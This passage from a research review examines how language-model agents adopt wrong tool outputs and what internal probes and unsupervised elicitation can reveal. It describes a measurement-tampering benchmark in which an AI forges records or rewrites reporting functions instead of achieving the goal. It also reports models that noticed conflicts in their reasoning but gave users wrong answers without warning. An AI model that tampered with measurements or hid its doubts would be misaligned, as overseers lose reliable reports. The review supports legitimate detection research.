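The figures are averages over the 14 models, which differed widely. In web search, Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 41 per cent of the wrong answers and GPT-5.4 nano 83 per cent. Muse Glimmer adopted only 5 per cent with the code executor but 68 per cent in search, so its resistance to one faulty tool did not carry over to the other.

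The code executor's average also combines very different adoption rates for different kinds of error. The models adopted 56 per cent of the wrong outputs that kept the correct sign but only 15 per cent of those that reversed it. GPT-5.4 mini adopted 99 per cent of the wrong logarithms and 49 per cent of the wrong powers. A logarithm can be negative but a positive number raised to a power can't, so the model probably rejected the impossible results and accepted nearly everything else. A fixed scale error never reverses a sign, so the 56 per cent figure better indicates how models would treat one.

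Larger models were also affected. Using 90 of the search questions, Yang and colleagues also tested Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found adoption rates of 49 to 59 per cent and override rates of 33 to 40 per cent. These figures come from one run per question, and the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.8's override rate runs from 26 to 54 per cent. None of the studies described here tested newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

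The errors had more chances to spread in longer tasks. In one set of tasks, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. With correct tools, they solved more than 98 per cent. When both tools returned wrong outputs, they solved 20 per cent using search and the code executor, and 26 per cent using the sub-agent and the code executor.

### When trusting the tool is reasonable

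Adopting a wrong output can be reasonable if the tool is usually right. Suppose a code executor is wrong once in 1,000 runs, while a model working alone is wrong on about 147 problems in 1,000, the average in the table. If their errors are independent, then when only one of them is right, it is the executor more than 99 per cent of the time. A model that always accepted the executor's answer would do very well in ordinary use but fail every problem in this test.

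The override rate answers part of this objection, because it leaves out problems that the model usually gets wrong. But the model cannot identify those problems in advance. The search test was also harder than it looks. The agents could search any number of times, but every altered set of results contained the same wrong answer, and the software removed results that still gave the right one. An agent could therefore find several websites that seemed to confirm one another because the same program had rewritten them.

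Models show stronger evidence of overreliance when they accept outputs that should have looked wrong without any calculation. In one version of the search test, the results answered an unrelated question, for example giving "11" as the name of the German chancellor. The models adopted such answers 12.6 per cent of the time. They adopted 24.5 per cent of the code executor's results when these were between 2 and 101 times too large or too small.

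Six models adopted 40 per cent of a code executor's wrong results, but only 2 per cent of the same numbers when the user stated them in the question. The models could therefore often detect that the numbers were wrong. However, the two tests also differed in other ways, and in the code executor test the models were instructed to use the tool to solve the problem. They may have adopted some of the wrong results because they were following that instruction, not because they judged the results to be correct.

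### Correct values in the reasoning, wrong values in the answer

Yang and colleagues also examined what some models wrote before their final answers. When Qwen3 235B in thinking mode adopted a wrong result from the code executor (173 cases), its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96 per cent of the time and the correct value 64 per cent of the time. For the 30B version (355 cases), the figures were 88 and 73 per cent. The larger model warned the user in 12 cases, and the smaller one in none.

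The label "conflict" also covered doubts about rounding or formatting, so the first figure in each pair may overstate how often the models recognised the actual error. The mentions of the correct value are less ambiguous, because in those cases the model had both numbers and gave the user the wrong one.

The GPT and Gemini models are harder to assess because their providers release only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out doubts that the full reasoning contained. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, only five of the 75 relevant code-executor runs had a readable summary.

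Most models made more tool calls when the outputs were wrong, especially with the code executor, which also suggests they noticed a problem. But only 4.2 per cent of the final answers that adopted wrong content included a warning. Muse Glimmer warned users in 53 per cent of its search cases, and without that model the overall rate was 1.5 per cent. A user who read only the final answers would therefore see few of the doubts the models had expressed while working.

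### Prompts and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tested three added instructions on six of the models. The first told the model to compare the tool's output with its own knowledge and the requirements of the task. The second told it to use a substantially different check to investigate any conflict, and the third told it to report conflicts to the user. The table gives the average adoption rates.

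| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Investigate conflicts | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Instructing the models to compare outputs with their prior knowledge reduced adoption of wrong outputs most in search and with the sub-agent, but it also made the models less accurate when the tools were right. In search, average accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2 to 90.9 per cent. Qwen3 30B accounted for most of this, dropping from 91 to 72 per cent. In the runs with altered results, it encountered the wrong answer in only about half the questions, compared with 90 per cent without the instruction. It was probably searching less often, which would help it avoid wrong results but also deprive it of correct ones.

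Investigating conflicts did not noticeably reduce accuracy when tools were correct, so Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. The effect of investigating varied greatly between models. With the code executor, it cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate from 60 to 31 per cent but left Gemma 4 31B's unchanged at about 20 per cent.

The test may understate how useful further searches would be in practice. The instruction was to seek independent counterevidence, but a second search returned the same wrong answer. With a real search engine, where only some pages are wrong, a different query might find a source that contradicts the wrong ones. The test is realistic, however, for an error that affects everything the tool returns.

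Reliability labels had a smaller effect. When every search result was labelled "low" reliability and the models were instructed to consider the label, the average adoption rate was 70.3 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent for "high" and 75.4 per cent without labels. Without that instruction, no label changed the average rate by a statistically significant amount. A provider would also need evidence that a tool was unreliable before labelling it "low". If nobody knew that the three thermometers in the cold store shared an error, the provider would label them all "high".

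### Training and steering

Training produced no reliable improvement. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned three models on examples of successful tool use, including some in which a model resisted wrong search results. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS 20B on the examples that included resistance raised its rate of adopting wrong results by about 10 percentage points and lowered its accuracy with correct results by 9.

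A second method trained the models to prefer a response that resisted a wrong result over one that adopted it. This lowered adoption in all three models, but by less than 5 points in each. A third method, reinforcement learning, rewarded correct answers whether or not the search results were correct. It mostly preserved accuracy, but adoption fell in only one model. The training sets were small, with 258 examples for the first method and 327 pairs for the second, so larger ones might work better.

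Activation steering changes the numbers inside a model while it generates text. Yang and colleagues recorded these numbers after correct and wrong outputs from the code executor, calculated the average difference between the two, and added a multiple of it during later runs. In Qwen3 30B, a small addition reduced adoption from 58 to 45 per cent on 100 new problems and raised accuracy with wrong outputs from 23 to 29 per cent. Accuracy with correct outputs stayed at 100 per cent. An addition four times as large reduced adoption to 3 per cent but cut accuracy with correct outputs to 10 per cent.

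The same small addition lowered Gemma 4 31B's accuracy with wrong outputs from 17 to 7 per cent, while the rate at which it adopted those outputs hardly changed. Steering Gemma in the opposite direction raised its accuracy to as much as 36 per cent, again with about the same rate of adoption. Accuracy also depends on whether the model can produce the right number after rejecting a wrong one. Adding or subtracting the recorded difference therefore does not simply raise or lower the model's distrust of the tool.

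### When misleading evidence is worse than none

A faulty tool can leave an agent worse off than a tool that returns nothing. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared three conditions in which the agent had the same instructions, available actions and eight-step limit. In the first, searches returned genuine evidence. In the second, they returned no evidence, so the agent had to rely on its own knowledge. In the third, they returned paragraphs from pages the agent hadn't requested. The main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several pages, and scored answers by F1, which measures how much their words overlap with those of the correct answer.

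| Model | Misleading evidence | No evidence | Genuine evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.3 | 11.4 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.7 | 22.3 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 52.7 | 65.8 |

GPT-4o scored 13 points higher with genuine evidence than with no evidence, and 50 points lower with misleading evidence. Assuming the evidence for each question is either wholly genuine or wholly misleading, searching would have to return genuine evidence about 79 per cent of the time to do as well as not searching. This estimate comes from a severe test on 100 questions.

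A score near zero may mean that the agent confidently gave a wrong answer, or that it kept receiving irrelevant paragraphs and used up its eight steps without answering. F1 alone does not distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues also tried a milder version, giving Qwen2.5 7B pages on related topics that lacked the required evidence. The model scored 9.5, still well below the 22.3 it achieved with no evidence.

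In a small trial, Qwen2.5 7B solved 83 per cent of school mathematics problems when its calculator gave correct results, 52 per cent when it got no feedback, and 14 per cent when the results were wrong. The faulty calculator shifted whole numbers by about 10 per cent, and at least 1, and decimals by at least 0.5. It returned the same wrong result each time the agent repeated a calculation, so the agent could not detect the error by repeating it.

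This is close to a constant scale error, but the minimum shift makes the error proportionally larger for small numbers. An agent that learned the approximate 10 per cent rule from large numbers could not use it to correct a result of 3. The reported accuracy does not show whether the agent tried to work out such a rule.

Zhang and colleagues tested two simple repairs. Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable helped only slightly. The other repair repeated each query and accepted the result only if the outputs were consistent enough. With Qwen2.5 7B, this check rejected nearly all misleading results when they were frequent, but the agent's answers improved only a little because it then had to rely on its own limited knowledge. The check made Llama 3.1 8B perform worse. It would also miss a tool with a fixed bias, because the tool's outputs would be consistent.

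Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, found a similar limit to retrying. They tested five agents on simulated tool faults and found that failures usually came from confident use of wrong outputs rather than from crashes. Retrying can clear a timeout, and for the weakest agent it raised the success rate on timeouts from as little as 30 per cent to 100 per cent. But an out-of-date database gives the same answer again, and the agent succeeded in only three or four out of ten such cases, whatever repair the researchers tried.

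### Recovering from a single wrong output

Agents do much better when the tool is wrong only once. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, only the first search was misleading, and later searches returned genuine evidence. Qwen2.5 7B scored 39.1, compared with 44.8 when all the evidence was genuine and 22.3 when none was.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, studied this case on a larger scale by taking successful runs on HotpotQA, replacing one tool output that the answer depended on, and letting the agent continue with unaltered tools. Across 3,175 altered runs with three models, the agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5 per cent of the runs that were judged. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 per cent, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71 to 78 per cent.

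These agents had two advantages over an agent with a biased tool. They could already solve the questions, because every run was originally successful, and later calls could supply the correct evidence, giving them a reference for checking the altered output. The cold store's thermometers, by contrast, would repeat their error at the next reading.

In 54.8 per cent of the judged runs, the agent reached the correct answer without saying that earlier evidence had been wrong. If the tool will repeat its error, this silent correction leaves no record for the next agent or for whoever maintains the tool, though it may not matter to someone who needs only one answer. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually did not notice wrong evidence that was fluently written.

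### The agent's own knowledge as the reference

In most of these experiments, an agent could detect the error because it knew something about the answer. Yang and colleagues found that the models adopted 60 per cent of wrong search results about facts that never change and 77 per cent about facts that change quickly. With the sub-agent, the rate was 24 per cent for well-known papers published before the models' training data ended and 55 per cent for papers published afterwards.

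The highest rate came from a test in which agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents by asking a sub-agent for a report. When the report contained a false statement that supported a wrong option, seven models chose that option 94.7 per cent of the time. The override rate was 91.9 per cent, but some of the overridden answers were probably lucky guesses, because the models had averaged only 40 per cent accuracy on these four-option questions without the report.

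An agent that can see could also check a tool's report against the image. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave a vision-language model images containing a particular object, along with a false report that a detector had found no such object. When the report agreed with the image, the model put the probability that the object was visible at 99 per cent. The false report lowered this to 14 per cent, and telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised it only to 46 per cent.

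Liu and colleagues also studied mistakes made by real vision tools, and found that the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one after 43 of 309 wrong outputs, or 14 per cent. They call this a rough estimate because two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed in 35 per cent of cases about whether an output was correct or could be checked. They propose a small program that decides whether to allow each tool call. It can save money by skipping unnecessary calls, but it does not examine the outputs, so it can't measure a tool's bias.

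The agent looking at an image could compare the detector's report with what it saw, but an agent reading the cold store's thermometers can't sense the temperature directly or recall today's temperature from memory. It has to accept the reading or find another reference, so a high adoption rate would not necessarily be a fault. A fairer test would measure how much uncertainty the agent reports and whether it asks for an independent check.

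### Errors that repeat from one problem to the next

A systematic bias repeats the same distortion, but these experiments mostly change the error from one item to the next. Sun and colleagues altered different digits in different problems. The search tests replaced each answer with a different wrong answer. In Yang and colleagues' code executor test, every problem had its own factor and was a separate run, so learning about one factor didn't help an agent with the next problem.

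Within a single problem, however, the factor stayed the same for every call, which made it a true scale error. Suppose the correct answer is 200 and the factor is 1.1. The code executor returns 220, even if the agent tries a different calculation. But if the agent runs a program that prints the number 1, the output is 1.1, and dividing 220 by 1.1 gives the correct answer. One known-answer test would therefore have been enough to correct the tool's outputs, even for an agent that could not do the calculation itself. The published rates count only final answers, so they do not show whether any agent did this.

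None of these studies keeps one offset or scale factor fixed across many different problems and tests whether the agent infers it. One easy experiment would be to have an agent solve 100 problems in one session with a tool that always returns 1.05 times the correct result, like the faulty multiplication tool described earlier. The agent could check half of the answers itself, at least roughly, but would depend on the tool for the rest. If it inferred the bias from the answers it could check, it should answer 200 when the tool returns 210 for a problem it can't check.

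The problems would have to vary in size, because a result of 210 instead of 200 could mean either a factor of 1.05 or an offset of 10.

How quickly an agent could learn the factor depends on how accurate its own answers are. If its estimates have independent random errors of about 10 per cent that average zero, it needs about 32 problems to detect a 5 per cent bias 80 per cent of the time. This assumes a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Finding the factor to within 1 percentage point would take about 384 problems. If the agent's estimates run 5 per cent low, an accurate tool will seem to read about 5 per cent high, however many problems the agent compares.

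Two comparison groups would make the result easier to interpret. One would use a tool whose factor changed randomly with every problem, so the agent could learn that the tool was unreliable but not how to correct it. The other would use an accurate tool, to measure how often the agent changed results that were already right.

Another version could give the agent several thermometers with the same offset and no other information about the temperature. It would test whether the agent asked for a reading in melting ice or reported the thermometers' agreement as proof that they were right.

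## What a model's internal activations can add

In several of those experiments, models generated text expressing doubts that did not appear in their final answers. A model's calculations may also reflect an error that is not mentioned anywhere in its text. Researchers look for signs of such errors in the model's activations, the numbers its network calculates between input and output.

Some recent experiments suggest that models register more than they report. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers swapped a word in a model's answer while the model was still writing it. They then measured the surprisal of the text that followed, which is high when the model gave that text a low probability. Surprisal rose in all 19 models, but almost none reported any tampering. Models that did mention something odd attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. In a similar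 test in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models continued conversations that researchers had altered. Fewer than 1 per cent of the continuations mentioned tampering, even from models that could identify it when asked. The models' only task was to continue the conversations, so failing to mention tampering is not necessarily an error.

Surprisal is a poor guide to whether a reading is wrong. A true reading of 12 °C in the cold store, taken after someone left the door open, would have high surprisal under a model, while a reading of 4 °C from the three biased thermometers would have low surprisal.

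A more basic limit is that activations depend only on the model's input and weights. If the only input is the readings from the cold store, the activations cannot reveal the shared bias any more than the readings can. Activations can help only if the model has other relevant information, such as a maintenance log or the code that altered a sensor, and its answer does not reflect that information.

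### How a probe works

For each word or part of a word that it reads, a language model calculates a list of activations at every layer of its network, often several thousand numbers long. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list as its input. The usual kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + c

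p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

A simple probe for wrong tool outputs might use only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. Activations of 1.5 and 0.5 give s = 1.5, which is a probability of 0.82 that the output is wrong. Activations of 0.5 and 1 give s = −1 and a probability of 0.27. To train the probe, researchers collect activations from outputs they know are right or wrong, then adjust the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit those labels, leaving the language model unchanged.

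A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so researchers test it on new examples. High accuracy on those examples shows that the activations contain information related to the labels. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the information is about the error rather than something that usually accompanies it.

The main difficulty is getting the labels. Yang and colleagues could steer models away from wrong code results only because they already knew which results were wrong. A system checking its own sensors for bias without ground truth has no labels showing which readings are wrong.

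### When every measurement agrees

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem very close to that of the cold store. Several measurements all indicate that an outcome occurred, and the task is to tell real cases from fake ones, in which an AI system manipulated the measurements instead of achieving the outcome. This is called measurement tampering. Roger and colleagues built four text datasets and created the discrepancies between measurements and outcomes themselves instead of training an AI to tamper.

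| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Example of a fake case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a diamond in a list called the vault | The vault's greatest shine and hardness, and its printed contents | The program removes the diamond, leaves a hard rock and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the accounts, according to GPT-4 | The AI forges the website and the transaction records |
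| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition, which triggers three changes to it | Whether the changed text has happy emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar changes |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description says | The results of several tests | A program meant to add x and y returns 2x, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

Each dataset has a trusted set of easier cases, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set, in which they sometimes do not. The detection methods never receive the true answers for the untrusted set. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted training cases and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40 per cent of the untrusted cases, the diamond is present and all three measurements indicate that it is. In another 10 per cent, all three indicate that it is present but it is gone. Relying on the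 measurements whenever all three indicate a diamond would therefore give the wrong answer in one in five of those cases.

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text. Predicting them well may require computing whether the diamond is really there, in which case the model's activations would contain the answer. The researchers then tried several ways of extracting it.

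One simple baseline is to train a model on only the trusted cases. Another is to train it on all the cases as if the measurements were correct, and rely on the model being less confident about the fake ones.

The method that did best on most of the datasets, called probing for evidence of tampering, uses failed tampering. If some measurements indicate a diamond and others do not, someone has probably interfered with them. Researchers train a probe to tell these inconsistent cases from the trusted ones, then apply it to cases where all the measurements indicate a diamond. The equivalent in the cold store would be a model that takes both the maintenance log and the thermometer readings as input. Suppose that washing the walls sometimes upsets one thermometer, so that the three disagree. The consistency check would label those days as faulty, and a probe trained on them could learn to recognise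 the effect of washing. It could then raise an alarm on a day when washing upset all three thermometers and the consistency check missed the fault.

Other methods depend less on inconsistent cases. A "dirtiness" probe learns to tell trusted positive cases from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fakes will look least like the trusted cases. Probing after concept erasure first removes the direction in the activations that separates cases where all the measurements are positive from the rest. A probe trained on the trusted cases then has to use other information. Exclusion fine-tuning trains the model's overall verdict without the untrusted all-positive cases, because the verdict might be wrong in those cases.

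### What the trusted cases supply

The trusted set contains cases in which agreement among the measurements is known to mean that the outcome occurred, and it includes no examples of tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest that developers could get such cases by having an AI imitate human demonstrations, before further training leads it to act in ways people no longer understand. The trusted set therefore works as a reference check on easy cases, and the methods are meant to extend the result to hard ones.

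Extending a probe from trusted cases to others can fail because the two groups differ in more than whether tampering occurred. Trusted programs in the function dataset have at most four lines, and trusted stories are always in very simple English, so a probe might learn to recognise length or style instead of tampering. On the stories, some probes trained on the trusted set ranked fake cases above real ones more than half the time.

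### How well the methods worked

Roger and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The table also shows, on the same scale, how well the model predicted the individual measurements.

| Dataset | Prediction of measurements (AUROC) | Methods that beat the simple baselines |
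|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | All four |
| Generated stories | 0.92 | All three probes, but not exclusion fine-tuning |
| Text properties | 0.84 | Tampering-evidence and dirtiness probes |
| Function correctness | 0.77 | None |

With a small code model on the diamond dataset, the tampering-evidence probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The ceiling was a model trained on the true answers. The paper is inconsistent about how close the methods came to this ceiling. Its results section says none came close on the diamond or story data, but its discussion says some almost matched it. The researchers' accompanying post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, is more cautious.

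A score of 0.93 would be useful in practice, but many real cases would be lost. If the scores of real and fake cases followed two normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that let through 5 per cent of the fakes would also reject about a third of the real cases. Of the 10,000 untrusted diamond cases in which all the measurements are positive, about 5,400 real ones and 100 fakes would remain, so the share of fakes would fall from 20 per cent to about 2. Roger and colleagues also showed that the threshold can be set without true answers. They fitted two normal curves to the scores of the two best probes and aimed to let through 5 per cent of the fakes. The probes actually let through 3.8 and 3.5 per cent.

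The diamond test leaves out cases in which the diamond is present but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. These cases made up half of the data the researchers generated, so the scores might be lower when tampering and success often occur together.

The failure on function correctness has at least two likely causes. The model could not predict the test results well, and disagreement among tests is weak evidence of tampering, because an ordinary mistake makes a program fail some tests and pass others. With accidental sensor faults, a probe might work if the faults it is trained on have the same cause as the ones it needs to detect. For example, a probe trained on cases where one thermometer was washed might detect cases where three were. But training it on a thermometer with a flat battery would not help it detect a batch that left the factory with the wrong calibration.

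The tampering-evidence probe also failed on a version of the stories that stated outright whether the auditor would find signs of tampering. The probe had probably learned to detect whether an auditor would notice tampering, which doesn't help when the tampering succeeds completely. Training a whole new model on the same labels worked much better, scoring 0.90 to 0.95 for some variants. None of these tests involved an AI that was learning to avoid detection.

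Researchers have done little with the benchmark since. A later review in the comments on the post counted only two citations of the paper. The reviewer doubted that anyone could build enough independent and robust measurements for most important tasks. A shortage of them would limit the method even if the probes improved.

### Consistency between a statement and its negation

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that seemed to need no trusted cases at all. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It adjusts the activations so that the average "Yes" text and the average "No" text look the same, which makes it harder for a probe to respond merely to the last word. It then trains a probe to minimise the following loss, added up over all the questions:

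[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Here p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the "Yes" and "No" texts, respectively. The first term is zero when they add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term is small when at least one of them is close to 0, so it penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
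|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers and have the same loss. As with judges whose accuracy could be 90 or 10 per cent, choosing the correct solution requires information from outside the method. Burns and colleagues chose the one that was right on more than half of the questions, so they used some labels.

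The loss leaves much more undecided than the direction. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any way of dividing the questions into two groups can achieve the lowest possible loss. Let h be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the rest. The rule could be as arbitrary as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of

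[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

because the terms in the first bracket cancel, and either h or 1 − h is always 0. With 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and every one of them has zero loss.

Consistency between a statement and its negation is compatible with every possible set of answers, just as the agreement between the cold-store thermometers was compatible with every possible shared offset. CCS leaves even more possibilities open, because its loss relates only the two texts in a pair and doesn't constrain how one question relates to another.

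However, a real probe is much less flexible than the one in the proof. It can only add up weighted activations, so it probably could not count letters. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not show which solution training will find. They argue that training will tend to pick out whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may not be the truth.

Their experiments support this. They used CCS to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. It worked well with ordinary prompts. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word every time. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copied, and included a randomly chosen opinion from her on each review. The probes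 predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

In a subtler version, which used questions about a text's topic, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. On the questions where her views mattered, almost half of the CCS probes learned her answer. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so a researcher who trained just one might have got either result. A thermometer reading in an agent's prompt could have the same effect as Alice's opinion, so a probe that seemed to reveal the model's own estimate of the temperature might only be repeating the reading.

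Adding more logical rules would exclude many arbitrary solutions. For instance, if some answers implied others, a rule based on counting letters would soon contradict those implications. But the opinions of a well-informed person who is wrong about one thing can also be logically consistent, and Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to confuse such opinions with the model's own knowledge.

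### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) uses a different kind of consistency. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses the probabilities a model assigns to labels instead of its activations. ICM searches for a set of labels that do not contradict one another and in which the model can predict each label well from the others. For example, if three sums are labeled "correct", "wrong" and "correct", the model should be able to predict the label on a fourth easily.

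Unlike CCS, ICM relates the questions to one another. When the training sets were small, models trained on ICM's labels matched models trained on correct labels. This is probably because language models have already learned much of what makes a sum correct, so correct labels form a pattern that they can easily continue.

ICM fails when nothing would lead the model to the right pattern. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. When they asked Llama 70B which poem was better without giving it the rule, ICM did no better than guessing.

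*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods succeed. It treats coherence as a preference for behaviour that has a short overall description, and proves that this is the best preference of its kind when a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. That preference would not help with the thermometers, because "all three are accurate" is a shorter description than "all three read 2 degrees high".

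Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods of this kind under less favourable conditions. Instead of ICM, they used a procedure that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy by repeatedly feeding a model's own answers back to it as examples. They also tested CCS and an "easy-to-hard" probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers and then applied to harder tasks.

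When the prompt showed someone agreeing with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly lowered their accuracy by less than 5 points. When the prompt asked whether political statements were true, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

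Another test is closer to the problem of a tool that is usually right. The methods had to detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sets that were 99 or 100 per cent safe sequences. Only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the smaller 8B model. Its labels came from a different and much easier task, so the rarity of malicious commands did not affect its training. This is some evidence that a little trusted information, even about a different task, can be more useful than many unlabelled examples.

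The methods were also overconfident on questions without a factual answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with statements of political values, some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but all of them gave the political statements scores almost as extreme. A high score therefore did not mean that the model's activations encoded the answer. The results may also overstate how well the unsupervised probes work, because the researchers used the true answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

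### Calibrating the probe

A probe can inherit bias from the labels used to train it. Suppose that a model takes in weather and power data as well as readings from the thermometers in the cold store, and that one of its activations tracks the true temperature. An engineer trains a probe on that activation to detect when the air is below freezing, using labels based on the thermometer readings. Because the thermometers read 2 degrees high, the air is labeled "below freezing" only when it is below −2 °C, and the probe learns that threshold. At −1 °C, it will report that the air is not below freezing. The probe could still get a perfect score on new data if the test used the thermometer readings as the correct answers.

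Random mistakes in the labels would do less harm. If a tenth of the labels were wrong at random, the probe would be less confident, but with enough data it would still place the boundary close to 0 °C.

Even a probe trained on correct labels may respond to the wrong thing. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that attributes human-like traits to AI models, notes that deception probes can react to villainous characters, role-play or talk of high stakes, whether or not any deception takes place. Probes can also fail when the subject changes or the sentences contain a negation. A probe for faulty sensors might similarly learn to recognise complaints in a maintenance log and miss a fault that nobody had complained about.

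Researchers can test a probe by giving a model a known property and checking whether the probe detects it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own calculations, altered the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in some runs and made only a sham alteration in others. A linear probe correctly classified 95.8 per cent of new examples, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Probes at two later layers made no mistakes on either this model or a version of Mistral 7B.

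This check matters most when a model reports nothing. If the probe can detect the alteration but the model does not mention it, the activations contained information that was missing from the model's report. The researchers excluded from their main analysis any places in the network where the probe did no better than chance, because the lack of a report there is uninformative. They also used a model trained to report the alterations, to make sure the rest of their procedure would recognise a correct report.

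Rare faults are harder to detect than alterations planted in half of the cases. Suppose a probe is right 95.8 per cent of the time on both good and bad tool outputs, and 1 output in 100 is bad. In 1,000 outputs, it would catch nearly all of the 10 bad ones but also flag about 42 good ones, so only about 19 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Natural faults may also leave fainter traces than deliberate changes.

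"Quirky" models resemble a biased tool more closely, because researchers have trained them to make systematic errors in certain contexts. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used them in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* to test detectors that flag activations unlike those seen in a trusted setting. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks, so a detector that catches one planted error may miss another.

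## Whether agreement justifies belief: arguments about perception and coherence

Contrast-consistent search could not single out the truth, because false answers can be as consistent as true ones. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about human belief, namely whether agreement among beliefs, perceptions or witnesses gives us a reason to think they are right.

### Beliefs that support one another

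A cook believes the milk is safe because she believes the cold store has stayed at 4 °C, and she believes that because the display has shown 4 °C all week. Someone could ask for a further reason at every step. The reasons must go on forever, lead back to where they started, or stop at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. Foundationalists say they stop, for example at beliefs that are self-evident or grounded in experience. Coherentists deny that justification runs along a chain of reasons. Laurence BonJour argued in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by belonging to a coherent system.

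Coherence in BonJour's sense requires more than consistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, he held that a system of beliefs is more coherent when its beliefs support one another in more and stronger ways, and less coherent when it splits into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies. The cold-store system's beliefs do well by this standard. Its beliefs that the thermometers are accurate, that the air is at 4 °C and that the compressor works fit together without anomalies.

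One objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it is unclear why it should indicate anything about the world outside them. Another is that any coherent system of beliefs has equally coherent rivals. For example, someone could believe that the air is 2 °C and that all the thermometers read 2 degrees high because the factory miscalibrated the whole batch.

BonJour responded by giving a special role to "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which arise without inference, as when someone looks up and believes there is a tree outside. He argued that if many such beliefs arise independently and still fit together, their agreement eventually makes them credible, even if none was credible alone.

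### Witnesses who agree

C. I. Lewis had already discussed this kind of argument in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), using the example of witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each may be unreliable, but a false witness could tell any of many stories, so two false witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one.

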